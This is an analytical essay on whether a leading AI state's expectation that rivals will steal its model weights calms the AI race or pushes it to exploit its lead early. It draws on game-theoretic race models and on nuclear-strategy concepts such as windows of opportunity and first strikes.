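# Use-it-or-lose-it pressure on an AI leader that expects its lead to be stolen

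## Model weights, leads and what theft takes away

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is an incentive to act now that comes from expecting an advantage to disappear. In AI politics, it applies to a state that has the most capable AI in the world and expects a rival to steal it, perhaps within months. Most writers on the subject have the United States in mind as the leader and China as the rival, but most of the reasoning would apply to any two states. Some think the expectation of theft calms the competition, because a lead that nobody can keep is worth less effort to win. Others think it makes the leader hurry to use its advantage, by force or in markets, before the rival catches up. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a thief takes.

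### What a thief copies

The AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which the network works through a huge amount of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake so that it does a little better. Once training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough chips.

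Finding the right weights is expensive. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, because they are ordinary computer files. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one consumer hard drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry it in about three and a half hours.

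Moonshot gave its weights away. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies instead keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access, so customers can use the models without getting the files. RAND, an American research institute, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in a 2024 report on protecting them, because a single theft captures the result of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that an employee can memorise an algorithmic idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Weights, however, take up terabytes and have to leave through a cable or on a disk, and a defender can watch for that.

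A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it and electricity to power them. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that a thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as companies use today's leading models could pay far more to run it than the victim paid to train it. That depends on how much computing each answer takes, which has been rising as developers let models reason for longer. This is a practical problem for China, which is short of advanced chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) cites an estimate that it takes four chips from China's Huawei to match one from the American company Nvidia.

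The thief also needs skilled staff. Weights are a long list of numbers, and running them requires software that matches the model's design. A participant in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing...*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guessed that working out an unfamiliar design from the weights alone could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years. That range is too wide to be very informative, and the participant thought the case unrealistic because a thief who could reach the weights could probably take much of the software too.

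Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief can learn a model's architecture from its weights but few of the methods that produced it, so the thief gets a working model but little help with building the next one. The exception is a model good enough at AI research to do some of that building itself. Banerjee imagines a company privately using a model that makes its research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, so Banerjee thinks the models most worth stealing are those the developer has not yet released.

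### Lead, theft lag and parity

Suppose that state A leads and state B follows. The dates are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | A finishes a new model, M |
| 1 May 2030 | B copies M's weights |
| 1 July 2030 | B has M running on enough chips to matter |
| 1 January 2031 | B would have matched M by its own research, without the theft |

A's *lead* is the number of months by which its most capable AI is ahead of B's, which would be twelve without theft. The *theft lag* is the time from when the model is completed to when B gets the weights, here four months. It starts at completion because B may steal a model that A has never offered to the public. *Parity* is the point at which B has AI about as capable as A's. In the table, parity comes on 1 July, two months after the theft, because B needs that long to find the chips and get the software working.

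This assumes that A does not build a better model. If A finishes one in June, B will still be behind when it gets its copy of M working in July. If B steals the new model with the same delays, it will have that one running in December, six months after A. Repeated theft in this case limits A's lead to the theft lag plus the set-up time, but does not eliminate it.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. It may hardly matter when successive models differ little, but it could matter a great deal when AI is speeding up AI research. In a 2026 policy essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic said that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and that this would be "enormously advantageous". Anthropic has a stake in that judgement because it is one of the companies whose lead is at issue.

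### Distillation and the rival's own progress

A can lose its lead even if nobody steals its weights. B can train a model on the outputs of A's model, which passes on some of that model's ability. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to refine another of its models for about $10,000, not counting the second model's original training.

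A rival can also distil a competitor's model by asking it questions in bulk and training on the answers. CNAS (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, stresses that this bypasses every defence around the weights, since the copier never needs them. The copier also needs less of its own computing power, because the leader's computers generate the training material. Distillation usually produces less than a full copy. Brundage observed in 2025 that even if DeepSeek had built R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's model o1, which nobody had conclusively shown, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various tests. Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, so A can prevent it by keeping M to itself and giving up sales. That would not stop a thief inside A's network, who can take a model that has no customers.

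B's own research would have closed the gap in January 2031 anyway. Following is easier than leading, in part because the leader's discoveries get out. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that if each further gain at the frontier takes more computing and data than the last, the leader needs more of both for every step than the follower does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes from evidence of this sort that first movers in AI will probably not stay ahead for long.

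That conclusion may not carry over to much more capable systems. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations, under different assumptions, of two economies competing with AI that can fully replace human labour. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead. In others, returns from the leader's better AI funded more chips and further progress, and a modest head start grew until the follower could not recover. The simulations show which forces matter, but not which outcome is more likely.

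Theft can't gain a rival more time than the lead would have lasted without it. In the table, B gains six months because theft brings it to parity in July, while research would have taken until January. If B had started only three months behind, a theft after four months would have gained it nothing.

### Losing exclusivity

Theft copies the model's weights, so on 2 May A still has M, running on the same chips and doing the same work for the same customers and armed forces. A loses only its position as the one state that has M, whereas a saboteur who wrecked its data centres would take away a capability. A may also keep most of its commercial advantage for a while because, as Banerjee notes, a thief with fewer chips and less scale would struggle to undersell the company it robbed.

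Many uses of M do not depend on A being the only one who has it. A drug that A's scientists find with M's help still cures people after B has M. A factory that M made more productive stays productive. Other uses lose some or all of their value once B has M too. These include breaking into B's military networks through flaws that B cannot yet find, and charging customers who have nowhere else to go. Expected theft therefore sets a deadline only for this second kind of use.

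Project Glasswing shows a third possibility. An AI provider gave a small group of large American firms early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, under terms that barred Chinese and Russian firms. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed, relative to the firms shut out. Once attackers have comparable models, the contest depends on the two sides' relative abilities and the special advantage ends, but the flaws already repaired stay repaired. The firms turned a temporary advantage into a lasting one by using it early, without attacking anyone.

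### Two predictions

On the first view, theft removes much of the incentive to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if the loser can steal the weights, the winner is not the sole owner of the most advanced AI for long, so winning is worth less. Losing is also less bad, because the loser soon catches up. If every month of sole possession is as good for A, and as bad for B, as any other month, then theft that cuts twelve months to six halves what the two states are competing for. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* describes the opposite extreme, where nobody can steal a model, whoever comes first could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to race is huge.

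The opposing view treats the expected theft as a deadline. A knows in January that B will probably have M running by July. Anything that works only while B lacks such a model has to happen before then, which leaves less time to negotiate, test the model or wait and see. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who favour racing what a one-year lead is for if the winner stands by while its rivals catch up. The candidate answers include a massive hacking campaign against China's AI programmes, air strikes on the mainland, licensing the technology to buy the rival off, and simply enjoying a year of rapid growth. Gwern suspects that real governments would drift into some easier stopgap. Still, a leader that wants its lead to have lasting effects must choose something while the lead exists. On this view, one well-timed act might secure most of the lead's value, rather than the value building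 up evenly each month, so a shorter period of sole possession brings the act forward without making it less valuable.

### Three decisions

Both predictions could be right, because they concern decisions taken at different times.

Before January 2030, A and B each decide how much to spend on the race and how much caution to give up. A 2025 RAND model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) treats this as a trade-off between the benefit of being first and dangers such as losing control of the AI or setting off a war. Expected theft reduces the benefit but has no obvious effect on the dangers, so it should favour going slower.

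By 2 January A has already paid for M and must decide how soon to use its lead. A short theft lag favours using it now, provided A has a use in mind that depends on exclusivity. If it has none, the deadline changes little. This choice also affects the earlier decision, because if everyone can see that the winner will exploit its lead at once and with lasting effect, coming first is valuable again and coming second is dangerous.

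The rival, B, chooses whether to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect strong incentives for sabotage, or even missile strikes, when a state believes its opponent is about to gain a decisive advantage. If B expects to steal the weights by May, it can avoid that risk by waiting. Waiting looks much worse if B expects A to strike in March. B's decision therefore depends largely on how soon it thinks A will act.

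In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged war unlikely overall, but thought a leader was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than a rival was to attack to prevent one. If they are right, the leader's rush to use its lead is the larger danger. They based this judgement on political reasoning about three scenarios, because no state has yet had such a monopoly to defend.

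## The claim that expected theft calms the race, and the replies to it

The calming argument is about how hard A and B compete before either has won. Expected theft makes winning less valuable and losing less bad, but doesn't change the costs and dangers of racing, so both should race less hard. This is awkward for people who work on securing AI models, because better security would then make racing more attractive. Jordan thought even small improvements would have this effect, since each one reduces the number of actors who could steal a model and compete with its developer for profits or power. Jordan left misuse out of the argument, and agreed that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security.

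Jordan also noticed that the argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that investors should be reluctant to pay for AGI. Several governments could probably steal a leading company's models, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI. The most likely explanation is that governments that steal models don't take many of the company's customers, so it still earns most of what its investors hoped for. The claim that theft makes winning worth less therefore looks weak for commercial profits, but it is stronger for military advantage, where the thief is the rival the leader wanted to be ahead of.

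### How far ahead anyone can get

According to *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the whole world. They seem to assume that some level of AI capability gives its owner this advantage even over a rival just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that it would take a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

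If so, the winner has to get far ahead, and theft makes that difficult. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which means a company can hold off a well-resourced state's top-priority operations. Most people who use the scale put AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could bring them to four or five. Without that improvement, a rival can keep catching up by stealing weights.

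Theft limits how many months ahead the leader can be, but the gap in capability also depends on how fast AI advances. If theft caps the lead at six months, as in the earlier example, and AI advances by one level a month, the follower never falls more than six levels behind. If AI starts to do most AI research and the pace rises to three levels a month, the same delay leaves the follower eighteen levels behind, which might be enough for domination after all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make it more likely that humans lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that theft keeps rivals close together.

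They summarise their case in a series of payoff tables. In the first, a state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft and other obstacles make a decisive advantage less likely. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 points whether or not it races, so it has no reason to race.

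Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the order of these numbers seriously. But their tables leave out half of the calming argument, because theft lowers the winner's payoff while the loser still gets 0, as if it had stolen nothing. A state that expects its rival to race therefore still prefers racing (1 point) to holding back (0). If theft raised the loser's payoff above 1, the best response to a racing rival would be to let it race alone and steal the result. They rely instead on the claim that racing provokes the other side, which might otherwise have held back.

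### Theft in a two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out the RAND model mentioned earlier, which can show how much theft would have to change the payoffs. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The winner's payoff is W and the loser's is L (A and B in the original).

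If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

Suppose first that the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(W − L), but it also brings on the cost c. Now suppose that the rival accelerates. Both countries will pay c anyway, so a country that accelerates too simply raises its chance from x to 0.5, which is worth the same amount. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

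(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

Theft changes W − L, the difference between winning and losing. As an invented example, let x be 0.2 and c be 15. Without theft, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. Suppose that theft halves the time the winner has AGI to itself, and that this moves 20 points from the winner to the loser, halving the difference from 80 to 40.

| | Without theft | With theft |
|---|---|---|
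| Payoffs for winning and losing | 100 and 20 | 80 and 40 |
| Value of the better chance of winning, 0.3 × (W − L) | 24 | 12 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 69, and 21 for the other | 57, and 33 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 45 each | 45 each |

Without theft, 24 exceeds 15 and this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates and expects 45, although each would expect 60 if both kept to the baseline. With theft, a country that accelerates alone expects only 57, so it does better to keep to the baseline as long as its rival does. The incentive to accelerate alone disappears when W − L falls below 50.

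The calming argument is only partly right here. If its rival accelerates, a country still gets 45 points by accelerating and only 33 by holding back, so both accelerating remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. Holding back gains a country 3 points if its rival also holds back and loses it 12 if the rival accelerates, so it is worthwhile only if the country is at least 80% confident that its rival will hold back. If theft narrowed the difference between winning and losing to 20 points, 40% confidence would be enough. More theft makes restraint easier, but each country still needs some reason to trust the other.

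The example also assumes that each country can steal from the other. If only China can steal, the United States gets 80 for winning, because China copies its AGI, and 20 for losing. China gets 100 for winning and 40 for losing. Winning is then worth 60 more than losing for both countries, the better chance of winning that comes from accelerating is worth 18, and accelerating is again the best choice for each country whatever the other does. Theft in one direction calms the race half as much as theft in both. American agencies may well be able to steal from Chinese laboratories, but the full effect requires both governments to expect theft.

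Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from partial progress in the meantime. If p is the chance that a round passes without AGI, both countries can stick to the baseline when

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c] < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round when both keep to the baseline and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. Let p be 0.9. With the payoffs from the table, the left side is 1 without theft, so the baseline has to earn at least a point more per round than accelerating. This seems unlikely if faster developers have better products to sell. With theft the left side is minus one third, so restraint can survive even if accelerating earns slightly more. Theft of the intermediate models would help too, because the faster country would keep less of what they earn.

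### After someone wins

Abraham and colleagues write that "once AGI is developed, the game ends." The winner receives a lump sum, W, that represents all the later benefits of coming first, and makes no further decisions. This simplification was reasonable because they were studying how countries behave before AGI, but it means the model cannot represent a winner that rushes to use its lead.

This matters once the winner has one more possible move. Suppose that the winner, facing theft and a payoff of 80, can hurry to do something with lasting effects while it alone has AGI. Hurrying restores the old division of 100 and 20, but accidents or fighting reduce each side's payoff by 10, leaving the winner with 90 and the loser with 10. Since 90 is better than 80, the winner hurries.

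Both countries can foresee this before the race begins. The difference between winning and losing is 80 again, so both accelerate, and each expects 35, compared with 45 in a race without theft. Theft therefore leaves both countries worse off without calming the race. If hurrying reduced the winner's payoff by 25 instead of 10, the winner would get 75 by hurrying and 80 by waiting, and the calming argument would hold again. The result depends on whether a few months' lead is enough to secure something lasting, and on how much hurrying to secure it reduces the payoff.

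*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds some of the missing moves. It starts with a one-off game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth but both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repeated play can support restraint. In Root's model, conditions for cooperation could come instead from the build-up of shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control.

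Abraham and colleagues themselves acknowledge another omission, that coming second might have advantages. Economists have studied this in commercial races, where a copier saves the cost of invention. If theft made second place worth more than first, W − L would be negative, and keeping to the baseline would be better even if the rival accelerated. This is close to Jordan's extreme case of a world with no security, where only philanthropists would be willing to pay for AGI.

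### Knowing what the rival has

Theft might also calm a race by letting the thief see how good the leader's AI is. Two equally capable states might each see a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be disastrous, each spends more as insurance, and each responds to the other's increase by spending more again. A state that has stolen its rival's best model is much less uncertain about the rival's capabilities, so it has less reason to spend on insurance.

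Even without a theft, the leader could try to reassure its rival by letting it query the model over the internet. But the rival couldn't be sure that it was querying the leader's best model, or that the leader hadn't deliberately weakened the answers. Stolen weights are better evidence, though they don't rule out a stronger model on another server.

Ignorance made the Cold War missile race worse. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, recall that the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could, but by 1961 it had learned that the Soviets had 4 to its 40. Accurate information about the Soviet arsenal would have removed much of the reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of information speeding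 up a race. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, everyone could see how far it had got, and President Eisenhower began to push the American satellite programme, which he had not treated as urgent.

The comparison with weapons also fails in one respect, because a spy who steals a model acquires the model itself, whereas an inspector who counts a rival's warheads acquires only information. The stolen model may then help its new owner build a better one. A state with several thousand warheads gains very little from another thousand, but a state that steals a powerful model and does nothing more with it may soon be far behind again. Theft also shares information slowly and mostly in one direction. If the theft lag is four months, the thief learns what the leader had four months ago, while the leader learns at most that the thief has a copy and has to guess what the thief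 is building with it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a formal model in which two states, each with its own level of research ability, divide their effort between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a state's chance of winning, and more safety improves the chance that the winner can use the technology without a disaster that harms both states. The researchers compare a case in which each state knows only its own ability with one in which both abilities are public, perhaps because espionage has made secrets impossible to keep.

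Public knowledge leads states to relax if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety to win if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how reliably the better performer wins. Public knowledge reduces the expected risk of disaster when luck matters a lot, and increases it when a small advantage almost guarantees victory. This weakens the calming argument, because the people who worry most about AI races tend to think a small advantage could be decisive.

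More information can do harm in another way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a newer model of firms in a race that ends in disaster unless they stop. The firms never stop if they have little trust in each other. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race on to disaster, and greater transparency can make things worse. A firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if every firm waits, none of them stops. Only very fast detection solves this problem, and stealing a model some months after its completion is too slow.

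### A thief with a fifth of the chips

Many defenders of strong security are thinking of a time when AI does most of the work of AI research. In a typical version of their argument, A has a model that can automate 90% of that work. Running at full speed, A's chips could produce a much better model in about four months, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, four months after that. B steals the first model but has only a fifth as many chips, so each step would take it about twenty months. On these estimates, A reaches superintelligence after about 8 months and B after about 40.

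Neither side is sure of the estimates. A thinks B might, with luck, need only five months for each step, or ten in all, while A would need sixteen months if it diverted half its chips to safety research. B knows less about A's progress than A does, and thinks A could be much slower than expected. Both therefore believe B has some chance of winning. Each fears that the other's superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence or its own political system, and neither can check the other's promise to go slowly. So A does not dare to slow down, and B has a reason to keep trying.

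Without the theft, B would need another 12 to 24 months to build the first model itself. Even if it did this in 12 months and then needed only 10 more, it would arrive after 22 months. A could spend half its chips on safety and still have six months to spare. A would also have an extra year to negotiate with B, find ways to verify each other's promises and work out how to share the benefits.

The case shows how theft can make a leader hurry, but it relies on A planning for something close to the worst. On the central estimates, A could work at half speed and still finish two years before B. The two sides also share much of the uncertainty. They start with the same model, so if the next two steps are easy for B, they will probably be easy for A too. To overtake A, B would need something A lacks, such as a large stock of hidden chips or a better research idea. But governments often plan for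 the worst when they think their survival is at stake, so the pressure could be real even if B's chance of winning was small.

In this case A and B both already have the first model, so they are racing for the next one. The calming argument applies only if B can steal that one too, and it might not be able to. Suppose an American company builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast. It does so mainly to make money, and the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model at once, and the US government responds by securing the company so that China can't steal anything more. But China still has the tenfold speed-up, so the United States races towards much more capable AI to stay ahead.

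This order of events is about the worst possible for the argument that expected theft calms the race. The theft has brought the rivals close together, and the new security has made the next model worth racing for again. If the company had been secure from the start, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

There are two main objections to this scenario. The first is that the lockdown might fail. Thousands of people need access to a widely used model, and it has to run on machines connected to the internet. Protecting it from a determined state would be very difficult, so B might be able to keep stealing each new model. The second is that a company that has neglected security would have to stop work for a while to install it, which would itself slow the company down. This objection seems less persuasive. A government that thinks it is months ahead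 of China is unlikely to accept a long pause, and if it did, it would probably be better to pause later, when more capable AI could help with safety research.

### Whether a smaller gap is safer

The case of the fifth of the chips assumes that a leader with a close rival takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same result in their model when both states' abilities are public. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap in ability divided by the enmity between the two states (how much a state loses if its rival wins), up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

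On this model, a rival that steals models during the race narrows the gap, which makes the race more dangerous. If both states can also expect to steal the finished technology, each loses less by coming second, so enmity in this sense falls and the race becomes less dangerous. Halving both the gap and the enmity leaves the safety level unchanged. In the lockdown scenario, theft narrows the gap but enmity does not fall.

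Other models suggest that a small gap between leader and follower can sometimes help. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and got help with civilian nuclear power in return. In the AI version, the leader shares some of its discoveries as it goes, and the follower gives up the race for the most powerful AI. Paying the follower in cash would not work, because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead. A follower that receives technology stays close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal.

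When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are also valuable, this bargain may be possible only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides accept it when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Theft could therefore make a deal possible by reducing the gap from three to two, or prevent one by reducing it from two to one. A follower that can steal the technology also has less reason to give anything up in exchange for it.

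*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) presents a companion model of when states use a dangerous technology before they understand it. Two states gain knowledge over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The first to succeed wins a strategic advantage, but a failed attempt can cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing.

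They find that a follower is most dangerous when losing would be very bad for it and its existing technology has a fair chance of success. It then uses that technology before it knows how to do so safely. In one of their examples, each attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster. If the follower catches up, it can use an equally powerful version with a risk of only 1%, so closing the gap makes the race safer. When the two states are less hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to be worth trying, the follower waits until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds to the danger.

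This only partly supports letting a rival steal. In the model, a state that catches up gains both the technology and an understanding of how to use it safely. Stolen weights would give it the technology without the months of testing, and it might be no more careful than before.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, whether the leader rushes depends on how it expects both sides to behave once they are level, as well as on how soon it expects the follower to catch up. In some of their examples, a leader that expects both sides to be reckless at parity uses a limited version of the technology while it is still ahead. If it expects both to be cautious, it holds off altogether because it is less worried about the follower catching up.

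The follower in this model catches up through its own research, not espionage, but Stafford and colleagues also discuss what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Evenly matched rivals might take fewer risks than rivals with a gap between them. But a state with a temporary advantage would have an incentive to exploit it by taking greater risks in the short term. Stafford and colleagues did not model this second possibility and left it for further study.

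## Closing windows and first strikes: two different pressures to act early

"Use it or lose it" comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes weapons that an enemy could destroy before their owner fires them. The United States keeps its land-based missiles in fixed underground silos, and a Russian missile would take about 30 minutes to reach them. A president who waits for the explosions may have few of those missiles left. Some Cold War planners therefore wanted sensors that would detect a Soviet launch early enough for American missiles to, in science adviser Jerome Wiesner's words, "be fired before they are destroyed" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2019).

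This policy is called launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that it would give the president at most ten minutes to decide. The warning could also be wrong. In October 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued that American sensors were not good enough to show whether the missiles were under attack. A month later NORAD, the North American air defence command, had a false warning of an attack.

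The pressure is strongest when the weapons are easy to destroy. Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* gives the example of North Korea, which has a small arsenal that spy satellites watch constantly. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, and bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false, so neither creates the same need to fire at once.

An AI leader that expects its model to be stolen is in a different position, because it would keep its own copy. It expects to lose only its monopoly, which may still be a reason to hurry.

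### Windows and first moves

In *Causes of War*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera separates the two pressures. A *first-move advantage* exists when whichever of two adversaries attacks or mobilises first benefits from doing so, which tempts both to move first. A *window* is a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline, so that state would rather fight now than later, while its rising adversary would rather wait. Van Evera uses "window of opportunity" for a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" for a growing exposure to attack.

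A government can feel both pressures at once. Before Israel attacked Egypt in June 1967, its defence minister argued that Egypt was about to strike and that letting it strike first would be fatal, which is an argument from first-move advantage. Arab armies were also gathering on Israel's borders, and Israeli officers estimated that each day of delay would add another 200 casualties if war came. This closing window would have been an argument for acting early even if Egypt had no plan to attack.

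In the example with invented dates, A has a window of opportunity that closes on 1 July 2030, when B gets M running. A would also face a window of vulnerability, but only if it expected B to later overtake it. B is the rising state, so it benefits from avoiding a fight until July.

AI policy writing often blurs these two pressures. A "first-mover advantage" in AI usually means the benefit of building a technology first, which may not involve attacking anyone. An essay from Australia's Lowy Institute uses "preemption" to mean launching an unfinished and unsafe AGI before a rival launches its own. A closing window also doesn't have to lead to violence. Anthropic warns that the "window of opportunity" to lock in an American lead may soon close, but it wants to use that window to tighten controls on chips and stop distillation.

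Having months rather than minutes should make A's decision safer, because A can check its intelligence, consult its allies and change its mind. But Van Evera finds that windows do harm in slower ways. Declining states take more risks in diplomacy. They rush negotiations, or give up on them because they doubt the other side will keep its word once it is stronger (the commitment problem). Rising states hide their grievances to avoid provoking an attack while they are weak.

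A thief has another reason for secrecy, because A could improve its security if it learned of the theft. So A may not know when its window closes. It might rush to act in March even though the theft would have failed, or still be rushing in August when B already has M. According to Van Evera, false windows have the same effects as real ones. He thinks large windows are rare but governments often imagine them.

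The two pressures also need different remedies. A state that fears a first strike can protect its forces so that an attack would achieve little. Protecting A's data centres from attack would not relieve the pressure of a closing window, because B can catch up without damaging them. A would need to delay the theft or have good reason to believe that parity with B will be tolerable.

### Fear of the other side's fear

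An advantage to moving first can create a spiral in which each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), in a chapter he first wrote in 1958. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, and either of them may fire in self-defence.

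Schelling asked whether such fears multiply between rational opponents. In one of the chapter's examples, each side gets 1 point if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other side will attack by mistake or irrationally. If we ignore each side's own mistakes, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both sides therefore wait, and because each can see that the other has reason to wait too, thinking about the other's fears gives neither side any further reason to attack.

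When the chance of an unprovoked attack is 60%, however, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so the side facing this risk attacks, and the other side foresees this and attacks too. If h is both the attacker's gain and the victim's loss from a successful surprise, attacking becomes the better choice when the chance of an unprovoked attack exceeds 1 − h. Fear doesn't change what rational opponents choose until the chance passes that threshold, after which war is certain.

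The spiral returns if the two sides rely on imperfect warnings. A state that makes its warning system more sensitive will miss fewer attacks, but it will also get more false alarms and be more likely to attack by mistake. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival makes its own system more sensitive too. Even so, Van Evera surveyed history and found only one weak case of war from reciprocal fear. States have more often struck first because they expected an attack for some other reason.

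### How a closing window could lead to a first strike

A closing window can supply that other reason. B may know that A's advantage will end in July, and see A's armed forces preparing to use M. If B puts the chance of an attack at 20% in January and 60% in March, its estimate has passed the threshold in Schelling's example by March. B then does better to strike first, even though it would have preferred to wait. A can see this too, so it can no longer count on having until July. Van Evera describes a similar sequence in 1914, when Russia mobilised early partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering going to war before Russia's new armaments were ready.

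Such a strike requires B to have something worth hitting. The obvious targets are data centres, because A can keep copies of M's weights on disks in many places but needs large numbers of chips to run them. In April, an attack that destroyed A's data centres would leave nobody able to use M on a large scale. In August, after the theft, B has M too, so the same attack would leave B as the only state using it. A could also regain its monopoly by destroying B's data centres. Each side can now gain by striking first, and must consider that the other can too.

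So parity closes A's window but may leave a first-strike problem, though probably a much milder one than with nuclear weapons. A surprise attack would have to disable most of the victim's computing, and the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. A could also do little with M in the 30 minutes before missiles arrived, unless it had prepared a cyberattack in advance and needed the data centres to run it. The danger would be greater if a few sites held most of a country's chips, which is more likely for B because it has fewer chips.

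Schelling's formula suggests that both states could reduce this danger by protecting their data centres better. If this cut h from 0.5 to 0.2, neither would strike first until it thought the chance of an unprovoked attack was above 80%. Schelling even thought it could be worth paying for an opponent's protection. By that reasoning, A would welcome better protection for data centres in the country that has just stolen from it.

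### What each side gains by waiting

Expected theft gives A and B opposite reasons about timing.

| | If nobody can steal M | If B expects to steal M |
|---|---|---|
| A, the leader | Is alone with M until January 2031 | Is alone with M only until July 2030, so has more reason to hurry |
| B, the follower | Has reason to stop M before A can use it | Has reason to leave M intact and wait, unless it expects A to attack first |
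| A third state with too few chips to run M | Has reason to stop M | Has the same reason, and soon two stronger states to fear |

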